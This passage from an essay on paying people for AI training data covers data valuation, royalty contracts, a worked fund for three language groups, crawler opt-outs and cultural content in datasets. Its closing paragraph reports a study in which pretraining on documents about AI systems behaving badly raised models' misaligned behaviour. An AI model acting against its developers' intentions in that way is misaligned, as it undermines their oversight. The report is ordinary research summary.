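Vincent and Hecht suggest that a fund that insists on paying individuals should give more weight to small groups, because this makes payments less concentrated. But small groups are hard to score, since a model trained on three records is useless and has no obviously correct score. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, tried different cut-offs below which a group is treated as having no trained model. The cut-off doesn't affect the final model, but on a credit dataset, changing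 it could move the median person's payment by about five times the average payment, and some people's by as much as 15 times. Beta(16,1) would presumably be especially sensitive to this choice because it gives small groups so much weight.

Banzhaf values were much steadier than Shapley values here, because they give very small groups little weight, but they were about as unstable when Diehl and Wilson changed the formula for scoring the model.

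Routine data cleaning can also change who gets paid. Naggita and LaChance (2025) filled in missing entries in nine datasets using 12 common methods, and the ranking of contributors depended on the method (*A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*). In a dataset on contraceptive use, records of women with many children were relatively rare and often had lower Shapley values. Ghorbani and Zou's face recognition experiment had the opposite result, perhaps because its test covered a more varied population. Naggita and LaChance advise against basing prices directly on these values and suggest agreeing on prices in advance.

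Norway has tried measuring the value of whole categories of text. Its culture ministry asked the National Library for evidence to help design a compensation scheme for authors. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 models of 7 billion parameters each, trained on different mixtures of books and newspapers. Adding both books and newspapers tended to improve performance, but adding fiction seemed to make it worse.

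A fund that followed this result would pay newspapers and give novelists nothing. Novelists could fairly object that the tests covered skills such as reading comprehension, translation and factual knowledge, but not storytelling. A test of dialogue or humour might have favoured them. The project does show that a government can compare large groups by retraining models, although this took 270,000 hours of processor time.

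### Royalties or fixed fees

If the measurements are this uncertain, contributors might prefer a fixed sum. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, work out when a royalty is better, using generated music as their case. Their unit is a catalogue, which might belong to one musician or a record label. Each contract has two parts:

payment = fixed fee + royalty rate × revenue credited to the catalogue

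The credited revenue depends on an attribution method, so attribution errors make a musician's income unpredictable. Musicians in the model dislike unpredictable income, and they accept a contract only if it is at least as good for them as staying out.

A company that cares only about profit would never offer a royalty in this model. It would have to pay musicians extra for taking on the risk, so a fixed fee is always cheaper. A royalty makes sense only if the company, a regulator or someone else also wants payments to follow contributions. The best rate is then

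royalty rate = informativeness ÷ risk aversion

with the result kept between 0 and 1. Informativeness is how much the true contribution rises, on average, when the measured contribution rises by one unit. It is 0 if the measurement is pure noise and 1 if it is perfect. With a risk aversion of 2, a catalogue with an informativeness of 0.8 would earn 40% of its credited revenue as a royalty. At 0.05 it would earn 2.5%, and nearly all its income would come from the fixed fee.

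Zhang and colleagues trained an audio model on real music from 22 artists, then retrained it 22 times, leaving out one artist's catalogue each time. They compared the true effect of each removal on 200 generated pieces with the estimates from two attribution methods, EK-FAC and D-TRAK. At most one of the 22 catalogues was measured precisely enough for a royalty to be better than a fixed fee. In a second experiment, with 100 artists and a model that writes musical notes, none were.

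The two audio methods ranked artists about equally well, barely better than chance, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about 1,000. The typical catalogue's signal was about a twentieth as strong as the noise. Only a classical artist with 31 tracks qualified under D-TRAK, and only if fairly tolerant of risk. Under EK-FAC, the same artist's scores pointed in the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues estimate that current methods deliver only about 10% of the benefit of perfect attribution over no attribution, and that the signal would have to be 25 to 40 times stronger to deliver half of it.

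For now, almost everyone is on the fixed-fee side. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution about royalties in *FU-AUTHOR*. In a small model, further training cut authors' share by 62.5% under one attribution method and 16.7% under another. The case for royalties, which Kandpal and Raffel stress, is that they let contributors share in the gains if a model turns out to be far more profitable than anyone assumed when setting the fee.

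If attribution improves, the owners of large catalogues will probably be the first to move from fixed fees to royalties. In the audio experiment, removing a larger catalogue generally changed the model more, which makes its influence easier to detect. That favours record labels, news groups and big platforms. A distinctive style seems to help too, so a small language community might qualify for royalties if its text were treated as one catalogue. Removing all the Yoruba text from a model's training data should make its Yoruba answers obviously worse, even though removing one writer's text might have no measurable effect. People whose manners and everyday judgements the model learns from millions of ordinary posts would still receive fixed fees.

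A fixed fee is safe for contributors but may be low. In the basic version of the model, it only has to match what the contributor would get by refusing. A successful composer can earn money from her music elsewhere, so she can demand a decent fee. A village with recordings of its elders' proverbs may have no other buyer, so it could be offered almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues warn that uniform contracts drive away distinctive musicians, who tend to have good alternatives. Distinctive language communities often have no alternatives, so they might accept a bad contract instead of leaving. A legal minimum fee would help these communities more than better attribution would.

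A fund could also combine the two forms of payment. Wührl and colleagues imagine a licence fee for all training data, plus small payments to an author when a model's suggestion closely resembles a rare creative element in her work. The small payments would reward a novelist with an unusual style, but a community's shared customs would qualify only for the general fee.

### A fund for three languages

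Suppose a fund has €100 million to divide among the speakers of three languages. The largest language group supplied 900 billion tokens of training text and has 10,000 claimants, the middle group supplied 95 billion tokens and has 50,000, and the smallest supplied 5 billion and has 40,000. Their languages account for 88%, 11% and 1% of users' queries.

The fund could pay by token, by claimant, or by the value of each group's data on a test. The test could weight the three languages by how many questions users ask in each, or weight them equally. For simplicity, we assume that each group's data helps only in its own language and that the model does equally well in all three. The value of each group's data is then its language's share of the test.

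| Rule | Largest group | Middle group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| By token | €90m (€9,000 each) | €9.5m (€190 each) | €0.5m (€12.50 each) |
| By claimant | €10m (€1,000 each) | €50m (€1,000 each) | €40m (€1,000 each) |
| By value, weighted by queries | €88m (€8,800 each) | €11m (€220 each) | €1m (€25 each) |
| By value, languages weighted equally | €33.3m (€3,333 each) | €33.3m (€667 each) | €33.3m (€833 each) |

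A member of the smallest group gets 80 times as much under the rule that pays her most as under the rule that pays her least. She does better when the fund pays by claimant than when it weights the languages equally, because her group has 40% of the claimants, even though equal weighting sounds more favourable to small groups. The largest group still gets the most per person under equal weighting, since it has so few people to share with.

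The smallest group gets more from payment by claimant than from equal weighting only if enough of its members file claims. If only 5,000 did, payment by claimant would give the group €7.7 million instead of €40 million. Equal weighting would still give it €33.3 million, or €6,667 per claimant. A community that expects few of its members to hear about the fund or manage the forms should therefore prefer equal weighting.

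Training data in one language can improve a model's performance in others. In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) treated languages as players in a Shapley game and measured how much each one improved a model's predictions in the others. Each language benefited most from its own text, but English helped several European languages considerably, and Chinese, Japanese and Korean helped one another. One language could help another more than it was helped in return. *ATLAS* (2025), which measured such effects between 38 languages, also found that adding languages can make a model worse at each of them, because they share the model's limited capacity.

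If 30% of the model's ability in the smallest language came from the largest group's text, the smallest group would lose €10 million to the largest under equal weighting, and each member of the smallest group would get €583 instead of €833. The smallest group's contribution to the largest language could matter even more under query weighting. If its text supplied just 1% of the model's ability in that language, the group would gain €880,000, nearly doubling its original payment.

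Cao and colleagues suggest, as one option, weighting languages by how many tokens of each exist in the world. This is reasonable for predicting a model's overall performance, but as a payment rule it would pay the least to languages with little written text, where new text is probably most needed.

### Merit, need and equal standing

Paying by merit is appealing because someone who spent thirty years compiling a dictionary should get more than someone who posted a few jokes. It can also protect people whom the market underpays. *The Fair Value of Data Under Heterogeneous Privacy Constraints in Federated Learning* (2023) points out that Shapley values reflect how useful the data is, while a market price reflects what people will accept, which may be too low. A nurse in Nairobi might sell her notes for a tenth of what a nurse in Boston would ask, but a merit rule would pay both the same if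 their notes improved the model equally.

The best defence of query weighting also rests on merit. If revenue follows use, speakers of the largest language bring in most of the money, and the contributors whose text serves them have earned it. But people may rarely use a model in the smallest language because it works badly there, perhaps because there is so little text to train on. Query weighting would then pay that language group less for a problem it didn't cause.

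The payments per person are even harder to justify on merit. The largest group has 90 million tokens per claimant, or nearly a thousand novels. Unless the claimants are publishers, most of that text came from people who never claimed, so paying each claimant €8,800 would reward them for other people's writing. A fund based on merit would pay claimants only for their own text and put the rest in a common pool.

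The argument from need is that €1,000 matters more to a poor family than to a rich one, so the same fund does more good if it goes to poorer people. In Vincent and Hecht's household simulation, giving $4,000 to each household below the median income reduced inequality twice as much as giving $2,000 to every household. Need might also include a community's need for a model that works in its language, which few companies will pay to build.

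None of the four rules measures need. People who speak small languages are not always poor. Icelandic has far fewer speakers than Hausa, but Icelanders are much richer. A fund based on need would have to look at incomes or at how badly models perform in each language, and these two measures could favor different people. Ordinary taxes and benefits could also help poor contributors. The best argument for using an AI fund instead is that a levy on global companies could reach poor contributors whose own governments can't tax those companies effectively.

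Equal standing can mean treating every person equally or every community equally. Treating people equally gives each claimant €1,000, while treating communities equally gives each language €33.3 million. Neither requires judging whose way of speaking or behaving is worth more to a company, which is a strong advantage when the contribution is a set of shared norms that no one person produced.

*Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) describes a small example of equal pay. Tattle, an Indian organisation that makes datasets for online safety, paid contributors from different parts of the country the same 1,200 rupees an hour. It shared out the leftover money as an extra 932 rupees, about $10.50, per workshop. Most contributors said they were satisfied, though they cared more about the project's goals than the pay. Equal pay was easy to defend there because Tattle could count everyone's hours,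 but it is harder to defend when one claimant has written a dictionary and another a single comment.

Equality between communities is also hard to apply, because somebody has to decide what counts as a community. If the smallest group persuaded the fund that its two main dialects were separate languages, it would receive two of the four shares, or €50 million.

Equal standing still seems the fairest starting point for dividing money between communities, at least if the fund is meant to produce models that serve all of them. Query weighting mostly pays for serving current customers, which companies already have good reason to do. The case for paying by merit is stronger within a community, where people can often see who did the work and could pay the dictionary-maker for her time without estimating her Shapley value. Merit also suits large catalogues whose influence a developer can test by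 retraining. The fund could then spend unclaimed money according to need, or reserve a share for small communities on that basis.

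## How payment changes what is supplied and collected

A fund can be divided fairly between communities without models learning more from any of them. For example, a fund might pay the speakers of a small language for text they posted between 2005 and 2020. Developers already have that text, and paying for it doesn't change it. The speakers might spend the money on new writing, but they wouldn't have to.

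Paying for future data can change what people write and record, but how much depends on what they would have done anyway. If volunteers write 1,000 encyclopedia articles a month unpaid, and a fund raises that to 1,100 by paying $10 per article, the fund spends $11,000 on 100 extra articles, or $110 each. Paying people to record a language that nobody has recorded is better value, because all the recordings are extra.

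Payment can also make some old material usable for training. Paying for a radio station's tapes from 1985, for example, can get them out of a storeroom and into a form that a model can learn from. This changes the data mix even though the payment can't change what the presenters said.

### What developers buy when text has a price

Paying for training data gives developers a reason to prefer large sellers. If each licence costs $20,000 to negotiate, negotiation alone costs $20 per million words for an archive of a billion words and $10,000 per million for an archive of two million words, which is 500 times as much. The 73 known deals fit this pattern, but a list of purchases doesn't show which small sources developers considered and rejected.

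Developers can also look for a cheaper way to get the same works. HarperCollins's deal cost the developer $5,000 per book, including the author's half, which is the $2,500 in the list of deals. Anthropic bought printed books and destroyed them in scanning, a practice *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) describes as a loophole. If a second-hand copy costs $10, the developer saves $4,990 and the author gets nothing.

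Developers can also replace human writing with synthetic text, which is written by a model. Synthetic text made up 40% of the training tokens for Phi-4, a small language model that Microsoft released in 2024. Microsoft used it to improve reasoning, not to reduce licence fees, so Phi-4 is evidence that developers can make this switch but not that prices cause it. Synthetic text probably carries over the habits of the model that wrote it. If so, a high price on human writing could entrench the norms models already have.

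Some text is free to use because it is out of copyright or under an open licence. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest collection of such text, which holds about two trillion tokens.

| Collection | Tokens | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Open Culture | 886 billion | Old books and newspapers |
| Open Government | 407 billion | Laws, court cases, patents, company filings |
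| Open Code | 283 billion | Computer programs |
| Open Science | 281 billion | Research papers and theses |
| Open Web | 73 billion | Wikipedia, Wikisource, Stack Exchange, YouTube transcripts |
| Open Semantic | 68 billion | Facts from the database Wikidata, written out as text |

Documents from the US patent office alone come to 200 billion tokens, nearly three times the whole Open Web collection. A model trained only on this data would learn from a lot of formal writing and very little casual conversation, apart from what people say in two million YouTube videos.

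English, French and German account for about two-thirds of the tokens. Latin comes fifth, with 13 times as many tokens as Arabic. Maltese has more tokens than Chinese, presumably because the EU publishes its laws in Maltese. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers but barely more tokens than Yiddish. Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, ranks above both, probably because a computer program wrote millions of short articles for the Cebuano Wikipedia. No language from sub-Saharan Africa is in the top 50.

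Much of the text is also old. In most countries copyright lasts 70 years after the author's death, and where Langlais and colleagues couldn't identify an author they generally kept only works from before 1884. The American newspapers date from 1690 to 1963. Many of these texts fall short of modern ethical standards, so the team trained a classifier to find toxic passages. Such a classifier can flag slurs, but it is less likely to flag an 1870 editor's assumption that a wife should obey her husband.

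For now, free text can't replace the web for training a leading model. Recent models with published figures trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens, and Langlais and colleagues say their collection of free text is enough only for small models. Their model of 1.2 billion parameters almost matched Google's Gemma 3 1B on a test of grammar in many languages (0.797 against 0.799). On a test of choosing the right ending for an everyday story, it scored 0.526 against Gemma's 0.594, and guessing would give 0.5. Other small models also did badly on the story test, so the age and formality of the free text may not explain the low score.

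Developers who add Common Corpus to their web data get a more varied mix, since the collection shares less than 1% of its domain names with the top thousand in FineWeb, a widely used set of web text. If they instead use it to avoid paying for web text, their training data will be older and more European.

### Which websites refuse AI crawlers

Owners who don't like the terms can refuse access. Researchers have measured this response in detail, mostly using sites' robots.txt files. In August 2023, OpenAI explained how to use the file to refuse GPTBot, the crawler that collects its training data. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) found that the number of sites naming GPTBot in the file rose from zero to 578,000 by November.

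*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early study, audited 14,000 web domains behind three popular training sets. The share of text from sites that fully refused at least one AI organisation's crawler rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% by April 2024. Among the largest and best-maintained sites, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and for news sites in that group it reached nearly 45%. Refusals often applied only to some developers. In one training set, the largest sites refused OpenAI access to 25.9% of their text and Meta access to only 4.1%.

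More news sites have since blocked AI crawlers, though the share depends heavily on which sites a researcher counts. *How many news websites block AI crawlers* found that 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers at the end of 2023, ranging from 79% in the United States to 20% in Mexico and Poland. Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*, reported that 79% of almost 100 of the biggest British and American news sites blocked at least one training crawler by January 2026. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, tracks a wider group of about 500 publishers. Its *AI preferences and opt-out signals* shows that 38% of them block GPTBot and 51% block no AI crawler.

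Outside news, refusal is much less common. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) checked the million most visited websites in August and September 2025 and found that about 11% refused GPTBot. The share was 25% among the top thousand sites but only 4% among shopping sites. Companies that want customers to find them have little reason to refuse. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) found that 82% of 569 startups' websites don't mention any AI crawler in robots.txt.

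Differences among news outlets matter more for a model's values. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared 3,668 outlets using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news sources on accuracy and political bias.

| Type of outlet | Share refusing GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High factual accuracy | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual accuracy | 8.4% |
| Low factual accuracy | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
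| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found a similar gap. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The rate for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023. Both studies use the same organisation's ratings, so they don't independently confirm which sites are reputable, but a few questionable ratings are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

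It is less clear that refusals have changed the training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of FineWeb text from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7% to 31.0% between 2020 and 2025. They don't claim that refusals caused this, and the comparison starts three years before most refusals. They also report much larger increases, of about half, for different periods. When they checked whether the educational quality of the text had fallen, they found that it had risen slightly.

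Developers keep what they collected earlier, so a site's refusal to be crawled mostly affects new writing. More than 20% of the tokens that FineWeb's educational subset gathered before 2024 came from domains that now refuse Common Crawl. A refusal also works only if the crawler complies, because robots.txt is a request that crawlers can ignore. Tests in 2025 found that crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl did comply.

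Some sites that refuse AI crawlers sell access to their content. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Bild and Le Monde allowed OpenAI's crawlers and refused others, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing deals. This is fairly good evidence that payment restores access, but only for the company that pays. By January 2026 the Wall Street Journal was on Tobitt's list of sites refusing every AI crawler in the analysis, including OpenAI's. Its owner, News Corp, has a five-year deal with OpenAI, so OpenAI may get the articles some other way. Counts of refusals better indicate what a university or a small developer can collect than what OpenAI has.

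Publishers that refuse AI crawlers can lose visits. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) compared publishers that refused the crawlers with those that had not yet done so, and found that visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of a refusal. A panel of real people's browsing showed a similar fall, though that estimate is less precise, so the missing visits probably weren't all bots. Some publishers let the crawlers back in during 2024.

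Zhao and Berman also looked at what publishers produced and found no sign that publishers were writing more. Compared with retail sites, news pages gained 68% more interactive elements, and the growth in new pages was mostly in images. If publishers are moving towards things a chatbot can't easily copy, developers will have less new text to license, whatever they offer to pay.

Many sites refuse AI training because of a setting that somebody else chose. By September 2025, more than 3.8 million domains used a Cloudflare service that adds a refusal of AI training to robots.txt (Cloudflare, 2025). In July 2026, Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* announced that from 15 September Cloudflare would block training crawlers by default on any page with advertisements on new sites. Unlike a line in robots.txt, a block stops the page from being sent. The default also covers free customers who have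 never changed their settings, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline* (2026).

The July plan would have applied to Googlebot, which collects pages for both Google's search and training, and few site owners can do without appearing in its search results. In August, *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026) described a version aimed at crawlers whose operators aren't open about what they do. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) then set out an arrangement with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets a site disallow training and stay in search results. Google and Apple already honoured such opt-outs, but Bing's support for them in robots.txt was still pending, according to *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026).

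Because the default depends on whether a page carries advertisements, it blocks collection from a local newspaper but allows it from a government office's website, a company brochure or a village's page about its festival. That could unintentionally shift new training text towards writing by people who don't write for a living.

### Whether pay attracts contributors or drives them away

Payment might bring in people who contribute nothing now. It might also put off volunteers, who can feel that a small payment turns a gift into a badly paid job. Experiments outside AI have found both effects.

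In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied Israeli school pupils who collected money for charity door to door in pairs. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, pairs promised 1% of what they collected brought in 154, and pairs promised 10% brought in 219. This is a serious worry for a levy that would pay each person a few dollars a year, because people might contribute less than if they were paid nothing.

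Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson also found, in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008), that payment can reduce supply. 52% of the Swedish women in their study agreed to become blood donors when offered no money, compared with 30% when offered about $7. The rate rose back to 53% when the women could give the money to charity. They found no clear effect among men. A data fund could copy the charity option by letting contributors send their share to a local library or a dictionary project.

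Rewards seem to work better with real donors. In *Will There Be Blood?* (2012), Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and found that more people came when the organisers offered gifts. But part of the increase came from people who would otherwise have gone to a nearby drive that offered nothing. Similarly, a website that pays people to write in Yoruba could draw editors away from the Yoruba Wikipedia, and the total amount of Yoruba text might hardly change.

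Question-and-answer sites are closer to the case of training data. On Google Answers, which closed in 2006, customers paid researchers to answer their questions. *Predictors of Answer Quality in Online Q&A Sites* (Harper, Raban and colleagues, 2008) found that the site's answers were generally better than those on free sites, and that higher payments led to better answers. In another experiment on the site, Yan Chen, Teck-Hua Ho and Yong-Mi Kim found that higher payments led to longer answers but not better ones (*Knowledge Market Design*, 2010). Researchers with good reputations did give better answers. Because answers are easy to lengthen, paying contributors by the word would invite padding as well as spam.

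Volunteers also respond to things other than money. Jana Gallus gave a purely symbolic award to randomly chosen newcomers on the German Wikipedia, and about 20% more of them were still editing the following month than among newcomers who received no award (*Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, 2017). An award costs almost nothing, so a fund that wants more encyclopedia articles should probably try awards before cash.

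In some places, volunteers are supplying less because of AI itself. *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (del Rio-Chanona et al., 2024) estimates that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. The estimate is based on a comparison with similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was harder to get. Paying people to answer wouldn't fully reverse this, because many of the missing posts are questions that people now ask a chatbot.

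Pay has its clearest effect where the data didn't exist before. Karya, a non-profit company in India, pays people to read sentences aloud on their phones in languages such as Kannada. Time magazine reported in July 2023 that Karya paid about $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage, and paid workers again whenever it resold their recordings. By then it had paid about $800,000 to some 30,000 people. That is roughly $27 each, or five hours' work, so for most of them it was extra income rather than a job. Karya caps each person's earnings at about $1,500 to spread the money among more people. This also brings in more voices, which a model needs to understand different kinds of speakers.

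African Next Voices recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, including Yoruba, with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation. If the grant covered everything, each hour cost about $240. At 150 words a minute, 9,000 hours is about 81 million words, or an average of 4.5 million per language. Common Corpus has 139 million words in Basque alone. Recordings like these can teach a system to recognise a spoken language, but they add very little to the text a large model learns from.

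People don't always need to be paid to contribute data. Volunteers have recorded more than 2,000 hours of Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, for Mozilla's speech-collection website, Common Voice, after a campaign by a local organisation. Kinyarwanda may be unusual, but a fund could pay organisers and not speakers if a community prefers that. Other communities will want to set their own licence terms before anyone records them.

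### Whether licensed outlets appear more often in answers

There is little evidence that signing a licence leads chatbots to cite a publisher more, though publishers often hope it will. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight chatbots excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. Over 60% of the 1,600 responses were wrong. A licence did not guarantee a correct citation. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, although the paper's owner, Hearst, had a deal with OpenAI.

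This experiment tested whether a chatbot could recognise an article, not how often it cites an outlet when someone asks about the news. A study of citations would have to account for the 71% of big British and American news sites that block at least one retrieval crawler and, as Search Engine Journal points out, may not appear in answers at all. If licensed outlets were cited more often, the reason might be that they let in crawlers that their competitors block, and an outlet can let crawlers in without a licence.

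Citations are also weak evidence of what a model has learned, because retrieval doesn't change the model. Much of its political vocabulary may come from a newspaper it never cites. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that a developer that trains on its users' conversations may also train on articles the chatbot retrieved during them, including articles from sites that refuse GPTBot but not the retrieval crawler.

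Payments for answers could still affect later models by changing what publishers write, though nobody has measured this effect yet. The Next Web reports that under Cloudflare's new Pay Per Use scheme, AI companies pay when a publisher's content shapes an answer, and that the search companies Ceramic.ai and You.com were the first to join. A publisher paid this way has a reason to cover whatever chatbot users ask about, and some of that coverage will end up in training sets.

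Refusal by owners is the best supported of these responses, since several teams have counted it in different samples and found it concentrated among reputable news sites. There is also good evidence that pay can produce new recordings in neglected languages, though the amounts are small. The claim that developers would drop small sources if they had to pay for them is still conjecture, because although the reasoning about negotiation costs is sound, only the developers know what they decided not to buy.

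## Whether a different data mix changes a model's values

If a fund pays for thousands of hours of Yoruba conversation and developers train on the transcripts, the resulting models will probably know more about Yoruba life. But they may still give everyone, including Yoruba speakers, the advice a well-educated American would give.

### Knowing a norm, reasoning by it and adopting it

Many Yoruba families expect a young man to prostrate himself when he greets an elder, and a young woman to kneel. A model has learned about this norm if it can describe it when asked. It can reason with the norm if it can infer that a family may have taken offence when a man waved to his future father-in-law from the car. It has adopted the norm if respect for elders shapes its advice when nobody has mentioned the Yoruba, such as when a user asks how to tell her grandfather he is wrong.

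Models have often learned about norms that their default answers don't reflect. For *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model questions from international opinion polls. By default, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the researchers asked it to answer as someone from another country would, its answers moved towards that country's, though they sometimes relied on stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language didn't reliably have the same effect.

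The BLEnD benchmark tests knowledge of everyday life in different countries, such as what people eat at festivals. In NormAd, the model reads a short scene and judges whether somebody's behaviour is acceptable by local standards. Defaults are harder to test, because the question mustn't hint at whose norms to use. The BBQ benchmark avoids such hints when testing for stereotypes. In one of its questions, Tanisha Jackson and Jenny Huynh both arrive at a courthouse for a hearing, and the model is asked which of them abstains from drugs. The text doesn't contain the answer, so a model that picks either woman is probably relying on a stereotype.

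A community may not want a model to apply all its norms to everyone. Few Yoruba speakers would expect a chatbot to tell a Norwegian to kneel to her boss, but they might reasonably want it to stop assuming that every user shares Norwegian norms.

### How far to trust tests of values

Researchers usually test a model's defaults by giving it an opinion survey. The World Values Survey, for example, asks people in many countries questions such as how important family is in their life, on a scale from 1 to 4. Researchers can ask a model the same questions and see which country's answers are closest to the model's.

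Political questionnaires are easy to give to a model, but the results are unreliable. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Paul Röttger, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models a popular one. The models often took a different position when they could reply freely than when they had to pick an option, and rewording a question could also change the answer. A single survey score therefore means little as a measure of a model's politics unless the researchers have varied the wording and format.

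Even a stable answer may not predict what the model does. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) cite psychological research in *From Surveys to Narratives* showing that people's stated attitudes often differ from their behaviour, and they suspect that survey answers are a poor guide to models' behaviour too. A model that rates family as "very important" might still advise a user to take a job abroad and leave her sick father with a carer.

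A better test is what a model writes when someone asks it a real question. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, did this with 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. They adapted the questions from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), a collection of conversations in which people in many countries talked to chatbots about things they cared about. Each model answered every question five times in its own words, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and found 92% agreement.

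This is much closer to how people use chatbots, but the labels don't record the reasons for an answer. One person may oppose assisted dying because she believes life belongs to God, and another because he distrusts hospitals, but a model that gave either reason would get the same label.

### How much culture each training stage contains

Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, counted how much training data concerns any particular culture. They had a language model label 5.6 million items from ten public datasets, recording whether each item had cultural content, along with its subject, task, language and the place it described. These are the results for six of the datasets:

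| Dataset | What it is for | Items labelled | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 860,000 | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instructions with example answers | 1.5 million | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Preferences between answers | 62,000 | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Worked reasoning | 110,000 | 0.8% |
| Aya | Instructions from volunteers around the world | 134,000 | 68% |
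| ShareLM | Users' conversations with chatbots | 2.9 million | 24% |

The "funnel" is the fall in the share of cultural data from 65% in pretraining to 12% in instruction data and 0.8% in reasoning data. Sahu and colleagues describe a steady decline from stage to stage, but by their own counts the share is higher in preference data than in instruction data. This is because mathematics makes up 42% of the instruction examples and only 4% of the preference data. Without it, both would be between 18% and 19% cultural.

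Some of the fall after pretraining comes from how the study counted. It labelled whole web pages but only the prompts in post-training data, and a 2,000-word page is far more likely to mention a holiday than a one-line request. It also sampled 100,000 pages in English and 10,000 in each other language, whereas most developers use a much higher proportion of English. The very low figure for reasoning data is easier to believe, because nearly nine in ten of those items are maths problems.

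The label "cultural" is also loose. It covers food, holidays, names and translation, so a request to translate "Final confrontation between the knight and crescent king" into Brazilian Portuguese counts as cultural. Human labellers often disagreed about what was cultural. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement among three labellers was 0.32 for English items. It ranged from 0.24 for French to 0.57 for Korean. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the scale, advised against drawing even tentative conclusions from scores below about 0.67. The labellers agreed much more about which place an item described, scoring 0.90 in English.

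Assessors who disagree this much can probably still identify large differences between datasets, but their judgments aren't reliable enough to decide an individual's payment. If a fund paid extra for "cultural" text, two honest assessors could easily disagree about whether a contributor had earned the extra money.

As Sahu and colleagues added more languages to each dataset, the share of cultural content levelled off, although the number of places described kept rising. How a dataset was made mattered more than how many languages it had. Translating an American maths problem into Hausa, for example, adds no information about Hausa life. Volunteers in many countries wrote Aya's prompts themselves, and 68% of those prompts had cultural content.

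A text's language also only roughly indicates which place it is about. Of the cultural items in Spanish that described an identifiable place, 32% were about Spain and 13% were about Mexico, though Mexico has far more people. In Portuguese, 74% were about Brazil and 11% were about Portugal. A fund that bought Spanish text without checking where it came from could easily end up with more about Spain than about Mexico.

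Sahu and colleagues also tested whether their labels could improve a model. They trained a small multilingual model on 3.1 million instructions and answers, once with the labels and once without. The labels raised its accuracy from 65.4% to 73.4% on NormAd, which tests judgments of behaviour, and from 41.3% to 47.3% on BBQ, which tests whether a model avoids stereotypes. Accuracy fell from 30% to 29% on BLEnD, which tests knowledge of everyday life. These abilities are worth measuring separately, since the labels improved the first two but not the third.

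The researchers trained both versions on the same underlying text, so the gain required no new contributors. It also can't be credited to the cultural labels alone, because they added the labels for subject, task, place and language at the same time. Training a finished model further on only the cultural examples, about 475,000 of them, did worse. The model's NormAd score rose by just 0.2 points, and its maths score fell by five.

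The counts measure a model's opportunities to learn about a culture, not the values it learns. Sahu and colleagues ignored the answers in post-training data and assumed that a cultural prompt would get a cultural answer. A question about whether arranged marriage is wrong therefore counts as cultural content whether the answer is thoughtful or contemptuous. They also say they don't know how much cultural text a model needs, or how much it forgets during later training.

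### Experiments that change the pretraining text

To find out whether pretraining text changes a model's values, researchers need to train models that differ only in that text and compare how they behave. This is expensive, and there are few good experiments.

The most careful study of this question concerns how AI systems should behave, not the norms of any human community. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with different amounts of text about AI. Adding artificial documents about AI systems behaving badly made the models behave worse. Adding documents about AI systems behaving well cut their score for misaligned behaviour (conduct that goes against what their developers intend) from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

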